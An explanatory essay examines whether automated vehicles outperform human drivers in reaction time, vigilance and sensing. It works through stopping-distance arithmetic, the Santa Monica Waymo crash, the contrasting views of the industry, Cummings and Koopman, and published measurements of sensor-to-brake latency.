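# Can an automated vehicle be superhuman in narrow driving tasks? Reaction time, attention and field of view

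## What the claim says, and the terms needed to judge it

An automated vehicle is a car, van or truck that hardware and software can drive for some or all of a trip. The best-known fleet belongs to Waymo, a sister company of Google, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that the service reached San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, in a limited form, Austin in 2024. IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers.

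Companies that build automated vehicles say their systems outperform people at particular parts of driving. They say the vehicles respond to hazards sooner, never stop monitoring the road, and have sensors that cover every direction at once. Waymo advertises technology that "never gets drunk, tired, or distracted". These claims about specific abilities are easily confused with a broader claim about safety. Waymo makes that claim too, saying its safety data show a system "better than humans at avoiding crashes that result in injuries". Either claim could be true without the other. A fleet might crash rarely because it keeps to easy streets, and a system with fast reactions might crash often because it misjudges what other people will do.

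In its safety report, Waymo (2020) split driving into four questions that people and machines both have to answer: where am I, what is around me, what will happen next, and what should I do? Quick responses, unbroken attention and all-round sensing help mostly with knowing what is around the vehicle, and much less with predicting what will happen next. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road and expects a child to follow it is using knowledge of children, which a wider field of view does not supply.

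### Automation levels and operating conditions

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) has six levels, which differ in how the machine and the person divide the work:

- At Level 0 a person does all the driving.
- At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed.
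- At Level 2 it does both, while a person watches the road and stays ready to step in. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2.
- At Level 3 the system does all of the driving under stated conditions, but a person must take over on request.
- At Level 4 the system does all of the driving with no human supervision, again only under stated conditions.
- Level 5 would drop the conditions, and no such vehicle exists.

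At Level 3 and above, the hardware and software together are called an automated driving system, which does all of the driving while it is switched on. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out that the levels describe features rather than whole vehicles, since a feature may be off or unavailable for part of a trip. Waymo's taxis operate at Level 4, where the claim of superhuman ability is clearest because no human driver contributes to the performance.

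The manufacturer assigns an automation level according to what it designed the system to do, not how well the system performs. SAE International states that no set of tests could verify the level. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, though their driving takes no exceptional skill.

The "stated conditions" are the places, roads, speeds and weather for which the system's makers designed it, known in the industry as its operational design domain. They can be very narrow. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Human crash records include driving in sleet, in unmarked lanes and on unfamiliar roads, so a fair test compares the system with people driving on the same streets under the same conditions.

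### Cameras, lidar and radar

Cameras record the detail that software needs to read signs and tell a cyclist from a signpost, but they work poorly in darkness and when facing direct sun. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to build a precise three-dimensional map of distances, but heavy rain and fog scatter the pulses. Radar measures distance with radio waves and works well in bad weather, but it produces a coarse picture. These strengths and weaknesses are widely accepted in the field, and *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review, and *ObsDriveBench* (2026), a test of how well models interpret scenes in bad weather, describe them similarly.

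Developers therefore combine sensors. Waymo (2024) described its sixth-generation system as having 13 cameras, 4 lidar units and 6 radars, with overlapping fields of view all around the vehicle and a range of up to 500 metres. No person has comparable sensing. But a parked van still hides whatever is behind it from both roof-mounted lidar and human eyes. This is called occlusion, and it limits what even the fastest responder can do.

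### Response time and stopping distance

Response time runs from the appearance of a hazard to the start of braking or steering. It has three parts, for people and machines alike: perceiving the hazard, deciding what to do, and acting. A person has to look the right way, recognise a child as a child, choose between the brake and the wheel, and move a foot. In a machine, sensors capture the scene, software detects and classifies the object, a planning program picks a manoeuvre, and a command goes to the brakes. Latency is the share of the machine's response time that goes on sensing, computing and passing on the command. The remainder passes while the software accumulates enough evidence that the object is a hazard at all. (Measured values for both come later.)

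In a laboratory, timing can start when a light comes on, but on a road another car may drift towards the lane line for two seconds before crossing it. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) identifies the lack of a clear starting moment as a main obstacle to measuring response times in real traffic. One proposed remedy is to start timing when the evidence first becomes surprising. Moving the start by even half a second matters, because a car at 30 mph travels 6.7 metres in that time.

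How much a quick response is worth follows from the stopping distance. A vehicle moving at speed *v*, whose driver takes a time *t* to respond and then brakes with a steady deceleration *a*, needs

distance = *v*·*t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

to stop on a level road. The first term is the ground the vehicle covers before the brakes come on. The second is the braking distance, which LibreTexts' *Sight Distance* derives for road engineers in a form that also allows for slope and tyre grip. Take 30 mph, which is 13.4 metres per second, and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared.

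| Speed | Response time | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 1.5 s | 20.1 m | 12.8 m | 32.9 m |
| 30 mph | 0.3 s | 4.0 m | 12.8 m | 16.9 m |
| 18 mph | 1.5 s | 12.1 m | 4.6 m | 16.7 m |

The table's inputs are illustrative. The response times of 1.5 and 0.3 seconds were not measured on a particular driver or machine, and a wet road would lengthen every braking distance. Road designers use far more cautious numbers. The Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT) assumes a response time of 2.5 seconds and braking at 11.2 feet per second squared, about half as hard as in the table, which gives a stopping distance of 197 feet (60 metres) at 30 mph. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) also cites 2.5 seconds.

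In the two rows for 30 mph, the quick responder stops in about half the distance, and the whole saving comes from the first term, the distance covered before braking. If a child runs out 17 metres ahead, a car that responds in 0.3 seconds stops just short of her. A car that responds in 1.5 seconds would cover 20 metres before its brakes come on, so it hits her at the full 30 mph. This is the strongest case for caring about reaction time.

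If the child is only 10 metres away, the quick car hits her as well, at about 22 mph. It needs 12.8 metres for braking alone, and a faster response cannot shorten that. Cutting the response time from 1.5 seconds to 0.3 shortens the stopping distance by 16 metres, and cutting it from 0.3 seconds to zero would remove only 4 more. The distance covered before braking grows in proportion to speed, while the braking distance grows with its square. At 60 mph the braking distance is 51 metres, so response time accounts for a smaller share of the total than it does in town, although each second of delay adds twice as many metres.

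### Avoiding conflicts and avoiding collisions

In the last row of the table, a driver with slow reflexes who has already eased off to 18 mph stops in the same distance as the automated vehicle does from 30 mph. The lower speed offsets the vehicle's fivefold advantage in response time.

Safety researchers distinguish conflict avoidance from collision avoidance. A conflict is a situation that ends in a crash unless someone brakes or steers. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) formally defines two vehicles as being in conflict when they approach the same spot and their arrival times differ by no more than a small limit (0 ≤ Δ*t* ≤ *t*<sub>c</sub>). A difference of zero is a collision. Conflict avoidance means driving so that conflicts do not arise, for example by slowing near parked cars. Collision avoidance means braking or steering out of a conflict that has already begun. In *Collision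 Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) build their study on this distinction and state that they test only collision avoidance. Their reference driver, a computer model of an attentive human, takes over from the machine when the conflict starts, at whatever speed the machine had chosen.

Response time matters almost entirely for collision avoidance. Unbroken attention and all-round sensing help with both, since a driver has to notice the parked cars before slowing for them, but noticing them is not enough. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, observed in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes but old drivers have much better safety records. The comparison is rough, because age also brings experience and different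 habits, but it does show that quick reflexes do not guarantee a good record.

### Three meanings of "superhuman"

The word "superhuman" needs a human to be superior to, and people who use it have at least three in mind.

**Better than the average driver.** Most comparisons of crash rates use this standard, including the one by IIHS, which compared Waymo's crashes per mile with those of human drivers overall in the same places. The average includes drunk drivers, exhausted drivers and teenagers using phones. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), an essay on how to measure the safety of automated vehicles, notes that a system that beats the average is beating a benchmark that includes the worst drivers.

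To test whether a system is **better than an attentive, sober driver**, researchers compare it with a reference driver. Waymo's longest-established one always has its eyes on the conflict and is never impaired. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that no such driver exists, because everybody sometimes looks away to adjust a control or reach for something. They still think the benchmark is fair, since reasonable driving means being attentive and unimpaired. Both points are right, because many people meet the standard at any given moment but nobody can keep it up for a year.

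"Superhuman" can mean **better than any human could be**, given the limits of the human body. Nobody can look forwards and backwards at once, or measure the distance to a kerb with a laser. A machine can meet this standard through its hardware alone, even if it has never driven.

Writers switch between these meanings of "superhuman" with little notice. Waymo (2022) described its model of an attentive driver as an ideal human state for driving. IoT World Today covered this under the headline *Waymo Tests AVs Against ‘Superhuman’ Driver* (2022), which applies the word to the model of a human driver.

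A claim can be true in one of these senses and false in another. For example, a system can crash less often than the average driver but more often than an attentive one. Suppose impaired or distracted people drive a tenth of all miles and crash 10 times per million miles, while everyone else crashes twice per million miles. The average is then 2.8. A system that crashes 2.4 times per million miles has a crash rate about 14% lower than the average driver's and 20% higher than the attentive driver's.

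An automated vehicle can also sense its surroundings better than any human and still understand them less well than an ordinary person. SAE International gives an example in its explanation of remote assistance, in which people at a distance advise a driverless vehicle when it is unsure what to do. A vehicle stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant, with no better view than the vehicle's own cameras provide, recognizes the object as an empty bag.

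On January 23, 2026, a Waymo vehicle with nobody aboard struck a nine-year-old girl who had crossed between stopped cars near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. She had minor injuries. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, states that the vehicle was traveling at 17 mph where the limit was 25, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the vehicle braked to under 6 mph before contact, and that in the company's model a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so on those figures the vehicle hit her with less than a fifth of the energy. If the company's model is sound, the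 vehicle's collision avoidance was superhuman even compared with an attentive driver's.

Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, replies that a careful and competent driver would have adjusted to the scene before any child appeared. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the vehicle "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at that hour (*ODI Resume*, 2026). So an attentive driver can mean someone who brakes promptly once the child is visible, or someone who was already going slower. Waymo's figures apply only to the first kind of driver. In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer reference driver model that can also represent someone who anticipates risks and stays out of conflicts.

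The stricter standard has a drawback. Changing Lanes points out that professional drivers follow no single rule for how cautious to be near a school, and that if every crash counts as proof of too little caution, no system could ever be cleared. It finds that worry hard to apply to Santa Monica, where a crossing guard, a queue of cars and children on the street were all in plain view beforehand.

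## Three views of the machine's advantage

The dispute over Santa Monica is part of a wider disagreement. Nearly everyone who works on automated vehicles agrees that a machine can brake sooner than a person and never gets sleepy, but they disagree about how much this matters on a real street. The companies that build the vehicles think it is already preventing crashes. Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who heads the autonomy and robotics centre at George Mason University, thinks machines are good at routine driving but bad at driving that needs judgement. Koopman thinks the usual comparison of reflexes measures the wrong thing, because a careful driver slows down early and seldom needs a fast reflex.

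### The case that machines remove human lapses

Two witnesses made the industry's case at a US Senate committee hearing on self-driving cars in February 2026. Farrah (2026), in *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, spoke for the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, whose members include Waymo, Motional and Zoox. He described "reaction times well beyond those of a human driver", a 360-degree field of vision, and vehicles that do not drive "distracted, angry, impaired, or tired". Peña (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, wrote in *Written Testimony* that the company set out to eliminate crashes due to errors such as impairment, distraction and speeding. He wrote that those errors "contribute to the vast majority" of preventable road deaths and that Waymo is "already making roads safer" where it operates.

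On this view, people crash largely because they drink, tire, speed or look away, and a machine does none of these things, so it will not have the resulting crashes.

Motional, which develops driverless taxis, adds an argument about sight. People see sharply only with the fovea, a small patch at the centre of the retina, so good drivers scan constantly. Motional's *Super Sensors* (2022) describes a vehicle with more than 30 cameras, radars and lidars whose overlapping views cover every direction in detail at once. Lidar and radar also supply their own illumination, so they can detect an object in the road beyond the reach of headlights. Motional concedes that the human eye adjusts faster than a camera when a car goes from sunshine into a tunnel.

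Farrah goes further, saying the sensors can detect people hidden from human view by vehicles or buildings. This is true when a roof-mounted sensor can see over a low car, but not when the vehicle is taller.

Some outsiders find the industry's case strong enough to call for haste. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, a 2025 post on Schneier's security blog, presents two comparisons with medicine. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, calls driverless cars a "public health breakthrough" and argues that researchers end a drug trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, because it would be unethical to keep giving patients a placebo. But a writer of the book *Driving Intelligence* thinks regulators would have halted a drug trial with so many deaths.

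Both comparisons are imperfect. Researchers stop a drug trial for harm when patients on the drug do worse than patients off it, not simply because some patients die. Trials also assign patients to the two groups at random, whereas Waymo chooses where and when to drive, so researchers have to reconstruct a fair comparison group from crash statistics.

The share of crashes caused by these lapses is less clear than the testimony suggests. A lapse may contribute to a crash without causing it. For example, a driver who is glancing at a phone when another car runs a red light might have crashed anyway. Farrah cites a federal study in which more than 55% of people injured or killed on the roads tested positive for alcohol or another drug. According to its title, the study covered only seriously or fatally injured road users, and a positive test does not show that the drug led to the crash.

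His figures on phones allow a rough calculation. He reports that 6.4% of drivers were looking at or using a handheld device in daylight, and that handling a phone multiplies the risk of a crash by two to six. If a share *p* of drivers run *R* times the risk of everyone else, the share of all crashes that would disappear if they put their phones away is

*p*(*R* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*R* − 1))

With *p* at 0.064, that is 6% of crashes if the risk doubles and 24% if it rises sixfold. The two figures do not measure exactly the same behaviour, and phone use is only one of several lapses. Still, a fourfold range for the best-known distraction suggests that the phrase "vast majority" covers a lot of uncertainty.

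Speeding is more often a choice than a lapse, which makes it an odd item on the list. Waymo (2023) counts obeying speed limits among its vehicles' merits, along with not getting distracted or drunk. Obeying limits may well be one of the more valuable ones, but it doesn't depend on reflexes or sensors, and a speed limiter could bring it to any car.

The argument also depends on the machine adding few failures of its own. Farrah writes of "removing human error from the equation", but Cummings argues in *Deploying AI*, a set of slides on the lessons of self-driving cars, that errors in coding replace errors in operation. Suppose people driving a certain set of streets have 100 crashes, 60 of them through lapses. A machine that never lapses, and is otherwise as good as a person, has 40. If it also misreads scenes that people handle easily, and this adds 30 crashes, it has 70 and is still the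 better driver. The advantage disappears only if its own errors add 60 or more crashes. The industry can therefore admit that its vehicles make strange mistakes and still be right that they are safer overall, provided the mistakes are few enough. The lapse argument cannot show whether they are, because it counts the crashes the machine avoids but not the ones it adds.

Smith (2026), in *Opening Statement of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, raised another difficulty at the same hearing. Driving in the United States is twice as deadly as in Canada and Australia, and as a South Carolinian he is ten times more likely to die in a crash than his friends in the UK. He pointed out that automated vehicles don't explain those countries' lower death rates. Americans drive more, which explains some of the gap, but Canadians and Britons presumably get tired and look at their phones too. This suggests that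 speeds, road design and enforcement determine how often a lapse kills someone. Smith still thinks automated driving could help, but replacing the driver is only one remedy.

If the industry is right, automated vehicles should most reduce the kinds of crash that inattention causes, such as running into the car ahead. IIHS found one of its largest reductions in crashes of this kind, according to Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar*. A fleet that crashed as often as people do on the same streets would refute the argument, even if it avoided the crashes that inattention causes.

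### Fitts's list

The idea that machines have speed and stamina while people have judgement is older than any self-driving car. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) were psychologists advising a US government board on the future of air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, they considered more generally which jobs to give to people and which to machines. They summed up what they knew in eleven statements, now called the Fitts list after the report's editor, Paul Fitts.

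| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly to a signal, and applying force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and adapting procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
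| Inductive reasoning, from cases to a principle | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The industry's three claims of quick response, vigilance and all-round sensing all appear in the right-hand column. Quick response is the first entry. Vigilance falls under routine work, since the psychologists noted that machines do not become "bored and inattentive". All-round sensing falls under doing many things at once, whereas they described a person as essentially a one-channel computer.

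Even in ideal conditions, a person needs more than 0.1 seconds to begin moving a control. In an earlier experiment, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in flight, then uncovered their eyes and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin when they had only their instruments, and 1.35 seconds when they could see the ground.

The examples of human strengths are tasks that no machine could do in 1951. People recognise their own car whether it is clean or dusty, in any light and from any angle. An experienced air traffic controller handles an emergency that differs from earlier ones by drawing on similar cases.

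Fitts and colleagues also thought that people make poor monitors. They called monitoring "one of the worst kinds of work situations" for keeping somebody alert, and suggested that machines should monitor people instead. Level 2 systems such as Super Cruise and BlueCruise give the driver the job they warned against. At Level 4 no driver has to monitor the system, but the people who provide remote assistance may have the same problem.

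The psychologists also suspected that people cope better than machines with overload, though they called any general rule here "highly problematical". Automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely in disasters when, in informed opinion, human operators would have got at least some calls through. Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with Cummings, describes a similar failure. She recalls that Waymo's vehicles halted during a power cut in San Francisco in December and gridlocked the city because they were waiting for responses from their remote operators.

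The list's makers meant it to be provisional, though readers often take it as a permanent division of labour. They compared people with "present-day machines" and warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". For *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, de Winter and Hancock (2015) put the eleven statements to 249 engineering students and to 2,948 people recruited online in 103 countries. Respondents rated machines above people at detection, perception and long-term memory, half of the abilities the list had credited to people. The ratings did not reverse for judgement, improvisation and inductive reasoning. The survey measured opinion rather than actual performance, but it shows how far the boundary had moved in most people's minds.

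A more basic objection is that it is a mistake to sort tasks into one column for people and another for machines. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reviews the critics before defending the list. Two of them, Sidney Dekker and David Woods, deny that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses. On their account, handing a task to a machine removes one human weakness but creates new ones, often in unexpected places. The driverless taxi is a fairly good example, since it removes the tired driver but adds a remote assistant, who may have to make sense of a stalled vehicle's surroundings at short notice.

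De Winter and Dodou reply that the list captures the main pattern in the history of automation, that people automate what machines do better, and was never a design manual. They grant that it leaves a lot out, including tasks that people and machines both do badly. This omission matters in driving, where human drivers and automated vehicles may both fail at a junction with contradictory signs.

### Cummings's ladder

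*Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) replaced the two columns with four levels, in order of increasing uncertainty: skills, rules, knowledge and expertise. The first three come from Jens Rasmussen's 1983 classification of human behaviour, and Cummings added expertise. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) applied the levels to driving. The table below combines her driving examples with her earlier judgement of how far machines could take over each kind of task.

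| Rung | What the person does | Example in driving | Scope for automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Controls the vehicle almost automatically, after practice | Keeping between lane lines | The best candidate, if sensors are reliable |
| Rule | Recognises a situation and applies a stored procedure | Stopping at a stop sign | Possible, if the rules are well established and tested |
| Knowledge | Forms a plan from a mental model when information is missing | Recognising a stop sign half covered by leaves | Partial: software can organise and filter information |
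| Expertise | Judges quickly amid many unknowns | Making sense of several conflicting signs | People do better, with software as an aid |

Cummings cites evidence that cars with radar brake much more effectively than people, and she thinks automation arguably should take over the routine handling of a vehicle, because people tire and have a neuromuscular lag of about half a second. She doubts the machine's ability at higher-level tasks, because its fast and tireless execution helps only if it has picked the right procedure, which depends on perceiving the scene correctly.

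Her 2021 article explains why she thinks perception fails there. People combine bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture from what they sense, with top-down reasoning, which uses their expectations to fill in what is missing. When snow covers part of a lane marking, a driver sees the visible fragments and infers where the line runs. In her account, machine learning has only the bottom-up kind. It learns which patterns of pixels go with which label, but not what causes what. Cummings gives the example of a driverless shuttle that collided with a lorry reversing slowly towards it. The lorry's driver expected the shuttle to back up and make room, as a person would have done, but the shuttle had no rule for the situation and could not drive in reverse.

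Engineers usually respond by collecting more examples of whatever went wrong. She doubts they can ever finish, since each new sensor or condition requires more data.

Some of her examples are now out of date. In 2014 she listed following a traffic officer's gestures as extremely difficult for a driverless car. Farrah showed the Senate a picture of a Waymo vehicle recognising and obeying a police officer directing traffic at a junction in Los Angeles. One picture from a trade association doesn't show how often the vehicle gets this right, but the task is now possible.

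If every task a machine masters is classified afterward as a matter of skills and rules, no success could ever count against Cummings's ladder. To be testable, her claim has to name in advance the situations that need more than skills and rules, and her driving examples more or less do that. Her view would be in doubt if automated vehicles handled half-hidden signs and conflicting instructions as well as ordinary drivers do, without remote assistance.

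A second weakness is that the ladder describes how people solve these problems, and a machine may reach the same answer in a different way. A vehicle with a detailed map can identify a stop sign half hidden by leaves without inferring anything from the visible half.

Cummings also argues that a pilot who has flown thousands of uneventful hours is less of an expert than one who has dealt with many failures in the same time. Waymo promotes its system as "The World's Most Experienced Driver", and Peña told the Senate that it had covered nearly 200 million miles. That is about 15,000 years of driving at 13,000 miles a year, roughly what an American motorist drives. By Cummings's definition, the system's expertise depends on how many odd and difficult events those miles contained and how the vehicles dealt with them. But a fleet of that size must have met more oddities than any one person could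 in a lifetime, and when engineers correct a mistake they can correct it in every vehicle.

### Koopman's careful driver

Six days before the collision in Santa Monica, a driverless Zoox taxi struck a door that somebody had just opened on a parked car. Zoox said that its vehicle had identified the door and tried to avoid it, but that contact was unavoidable. Both companies stressed how suddenly the hazard had appeared, but Koopman, who discusses the two crashes together, thinks their accounts began too late.

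When a car has just parked in a busy shopping district, a careful driver may expect its door to open, and will slow down or move over. Near a school in the morning, the same driver expects children. Koopman calls a child appearing between double-parked cars "not an exotic, unexpected event". He admits that without video nobody outside Zoox can tell whether there was any warning of the door. Cummings made a similar point about Santa Monica, telling Axios that she wanted Waymo to release video of what the child was doing before emerging.

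He argues more generally that "there is more to avoiding crashes than reacting quickly", so he objects to reference drivers like Waymo's, which take over only once the conflict exists. In his book *Embodied AI Safety*, he calls such models useful, but insufficient on their own to show that a vehicle was not negligent.

A little arithmetic shows what is at stake:

crashes per mile = conflicts per mile × share of conflicts that end in a crash

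Suppose a cautious person gets into 10 conflicts over some distance and crashes in one of them. A machine with excellent reflexes gets into 40 conflicts over the same distance and also crashes in one. The two are equally safe, but the machine looks four times better in a test that begins when the conflict begins, because it crashes in a smaller share of its conflicts.

So Koopman is right about what such contests can measure. His point has less force against crash records, because a count of crashes per mile includes both factors. If a fleet kept making errors that led to conflicts, some of those conflicts would end in crashes and raise the count.

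He has a different complaint about records. He writes that statistical safety will not win public acceptance, and that companies need to be able to say "better than a human driver" crash by crash. The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state highway safety offices, takes the opposite view. In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), its chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, asks that the vehicles be judged by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video". Adkins's approach is better for estimating overall safety, since one crash provides almost no information about the crash rate. But one crash can reveal a particular fault, such as failing to slow beside a school, that a good average would hide.

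Koopman's argument is compatible with a machine that both slows early and brakes fast, and Waymo says it has built one. Waymo reported in 2022 that, in its simulations of fatal crashes, its system prevented more than half of the avoidable collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing to let a vehicle ahead complete a left turn. Koopman's description of a robot that drives obliviously at the posted limit also does not quite fit the vehicle in Santa Monica, which was travelling below the limit, though it may still have been going too fast.

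Koopman's view assumes that real drivers, not just ideal ones, slow down when there are signs of danger, and that most serious conflicts give some warning. Many parents would dispute the first assumption about the traffic outside their school. The second may fail when a car runs a red light at speed, because there may be nothing to notice until it enters the junction, and response time then matters a great deal. If most serious crashes were like that, Koopman's point would be true but of little importance. A direct test would compare how fast automated vehicles and human drivers pass the same school at the same hour, on the many mornings when nothing happens.

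### Where the three positions part

The oldest disagreement, about response time, is the easiest to settle by measurement. Farrah gave the Senate no figure for "well beyond". The 1951 pilots were disoriented, and Cummings's half second includes only nerve and muscle delays, so neither number describes a driver meeting a hazard in traffic. The size of the machine's advantage matters because a car at 30 mph travels less than 3 metres in a fifth of a second.

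The industry's estimate of the share of crashes caused by inattention is high partly because it combines drink, drugs, speeding, fatigue and distraction into one total. Only some of these have to do with attention, and an automated system would provide part of the benefit just by keeping to the speed limit and being unaffected by alcohol.

Motional stresses that its sensors cover every direction, day and night, while Cummings asks whether the software correctly interprets what they detect. A crash in which an object lay outside the sensors' view supports neither position very well, because a person would probably have missed it too. The most informative cases are those in which the object was clearly in the data but the software misidentified it or wrongly predicted what it would do.

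Even people who accept the same statistics disagree about which human standard to use. Adkins wants "progress, not perfection", which makes today's drivers the benchmark. Streetsblog, which campaigns against dependence on cars, accepts that Waymo beats that benchmark but calls it far too low. It prefers to compare cars with public transport, whose passengers die at about a tenth of the rate of drivers. Smith's comparison with Britain would set the standard at what human drivers already achieve in a safer country. Koopman wants to compare the automated vehicle with a careful human driver in each individual crash.

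The weight of rare events is the hardest of the five to estimate. If a situation turns up once in a million miles and a system crashes in one of every five such cases, the situation adds 0.2 crashes per million miles, which would hardly show in a comparison of crash rates. Over 100 million miles, it adds 20 crashes, and if one in twenty were fatal, there would be one death. The average for all driving in the United States is about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. A single badly handled situation could therefore offset most of the lives saved by the machine's better attention while barely changing its crash rate.

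## How fast an automated vehicle responds

Measuring an automated vehicle's advantage in reaction time requires timing the whole path from sensor to brake, and few companies have published such timings. PerceptIn, a small maker of driverless pods and shuttles, did so in 2020. In *Building the Computing System for Autonomous Micromobility Vehicles*, Yu, Hu and colleagues timed each stage on vehicles that carried passengers at up to 20 mph around Japanese tourist sites, a Swiss university campus and a few other places. The timings show how the response time divides among the stages, but they don't indicate how fast a present-day driverless taxi responds, because the computers are long out of date and the vehicles had cameras, radar and sonar but no lidar.

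### From sensor to brake

The response time starts when a camera captures something new in the road. A chip turns the raw readings into a usable image and synchronizes it with the readings from the other sensors. This sensing stage took almost half of the computing time, which the engineers said went against conventional wisdom.

In the perception stage, the software works out where the vehicle is and what surrounds it. These two jobs run in parallel, so the stage takes as long as the slower one. Understanding the scene took 77 milliseconds (ms) and locating the vehicle took 24 ms. When both jobs shared one graphics chip, they interfered with each other and understanding the scene took 120 ms, so the engineers moved the location software to a separate chip. Planning took only about 1% of the total, though these vehicles did little more than keep to a lane or change lanes.

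Together these stages averaged 164 ms. The command then took 1 ms to cross the data bus (the wiring that links a vehicle's control units), and the mechanical parts took another 19 ms to start reacting. At their typical speed of 5.6 metres per second (12.5 mph), the vehicles braked at about 4 metres per second squared. From these figures, the stopping-distance formula gives the distance to the nearest object they could avoid.

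| | Average case | Slowest case |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 164 ms | 740 ms |
| Data bus | 1 ms | 1 ms |
| Mechanical delay | 19 ms | 19 ms |
| Distance before braking | 1.0 m | 4.3 m |
| Braking distance | 4 m | 4 m |
| Nearest avoidable object | 5 m | 8.3 m |

The average total of 184 ms is a latency, and the full response time is longer. If an object appears just after a camera has taken one image, the camera doesn't capture it until the next. If the software needs three images to recognise a person and the camera takes ten a second, waiting for the second and third images adds another 0.2 seconds.

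A high rate of commands does not imply a short delay, so a company's advertised update rate does not show how old its system's information is. PerceptIn's vehicles had to issue ten commands a second, one every 100 ms, although each took 164 ms to prepare. They managed this by starting on the next image before they had finished processing the previous one.

### Why the slowest cases matter most

PerceptIn's computing time averaged 164 ms, close to its best of 149 ms, but the slowest case took more than four times as long as the average, and a hazard can appear during a slow cycle. Suppose a child steps out 6 metres ahead of one of PerceptIn's pods. On an average cycle, the pod stops with a metre to spare. On the slowest cycle, it travels 4.3 metres before the brakes act, which leaves only 1.7 metres for braking, and it hits the child at about 9 mph.

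Rare delays also happen often because an automated vehicle issues commands continuously. At ten commands a second, it issues 36,000 an hour, so a delay that affects one command in 10,000 happens three or four times an hour. Nearly all of these delays are harmless because nothing is in the vehicle's way.

The software located the vehicle by tracking visual landmarks from one image to the next. When the scene changed a lot between images, it had to find new landmarks, which took longer. Yu and colleagues attributed most of the variation in its timing to the complexity of the scene. Delays and hazards are both most likely on busy streets, so the average understates the risk.

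The engineers dealt with this by sending radar and sonar measurements of the distance to the nearest object ahead straight to the vehicle's control unit, bypassing the main computer. This path took as little as 30 ms and could stop the vehicle for an object 4.1 metres away, almost the physical limit. However, it could only stop the vehicle and could not identify the object. The vehicles drove on their ordinary software more than 90% of the time, and the engineers wanted to keep that share high because sudden braking makes the ride unpleasant.

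### What developers disclose now

Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (August 20, 2026) describes a system that decides "within milliseconds", entirely on board. It reports that Waymo has "significantly lowered" the latency from pixels to actuation, which is the time from the camera image to the movement of the brakes or steering, but it gives no figure. "Within milliseconds" could describe a latency of 50 ms or PerceptIn's 740 ms.

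Waymo wrote that it had optimized "across every percentile", which implies that it worked on the slowest cases as well as the typical one. It also runs two computing units in parallel, so one can keep running if the other fails.

ServeTheHome's *Waymo Sensor Fusion Processor at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a chip, presented at a yearly processor conference, that starts refining an image a few hundred lines behind the camera's readout. The chip runs long fixed sequences of instructions with no caching and no branches. Caching and branches make ordinary processors faster on average but harder to predict, so leaving them out is a sensible way to reduce the longest delays. Combining several frames gives a cleaner picture at night but takes longer. Waymo presented its gains as a relative speed-up, which doesn't give the actual delay, since a system that has become twice as fast may have gone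 from 100 ms to 50 or from 600 to 300. The design goal Waymo described covers only the path from the first pixel to the encoded summary that later software reads, which leaves out planning and braking.

*(hu)Man vs. Machine* (Amaritei, Blackadder and colleagues, 2026) reports an end-to-end latency of 277 ms for a driverless student racing system from Oxford Brookes University. It compares this with 600 to 700 ms for people driving ordinary cars and about 330 ms for elite racing drivers who only had to press a button when they saw a signal. By these figures, the system is faster than both groups. However, the software had the fairly easy task of following coloured cones round a track, and pressing a button involves no decision about what to do.

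Amaritei and colleagues are wary of the comparison. A racing driver who knows the circuit expects the next corner and may begin to act before there is anything to react to. Driverless race cars have also been slower than people over a lap. Despite having multiple sensors, the best car in the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League was 10 seconds behind the professional driver Daniil Kvyat in 2024 and 1.5 seconds behind the next season.

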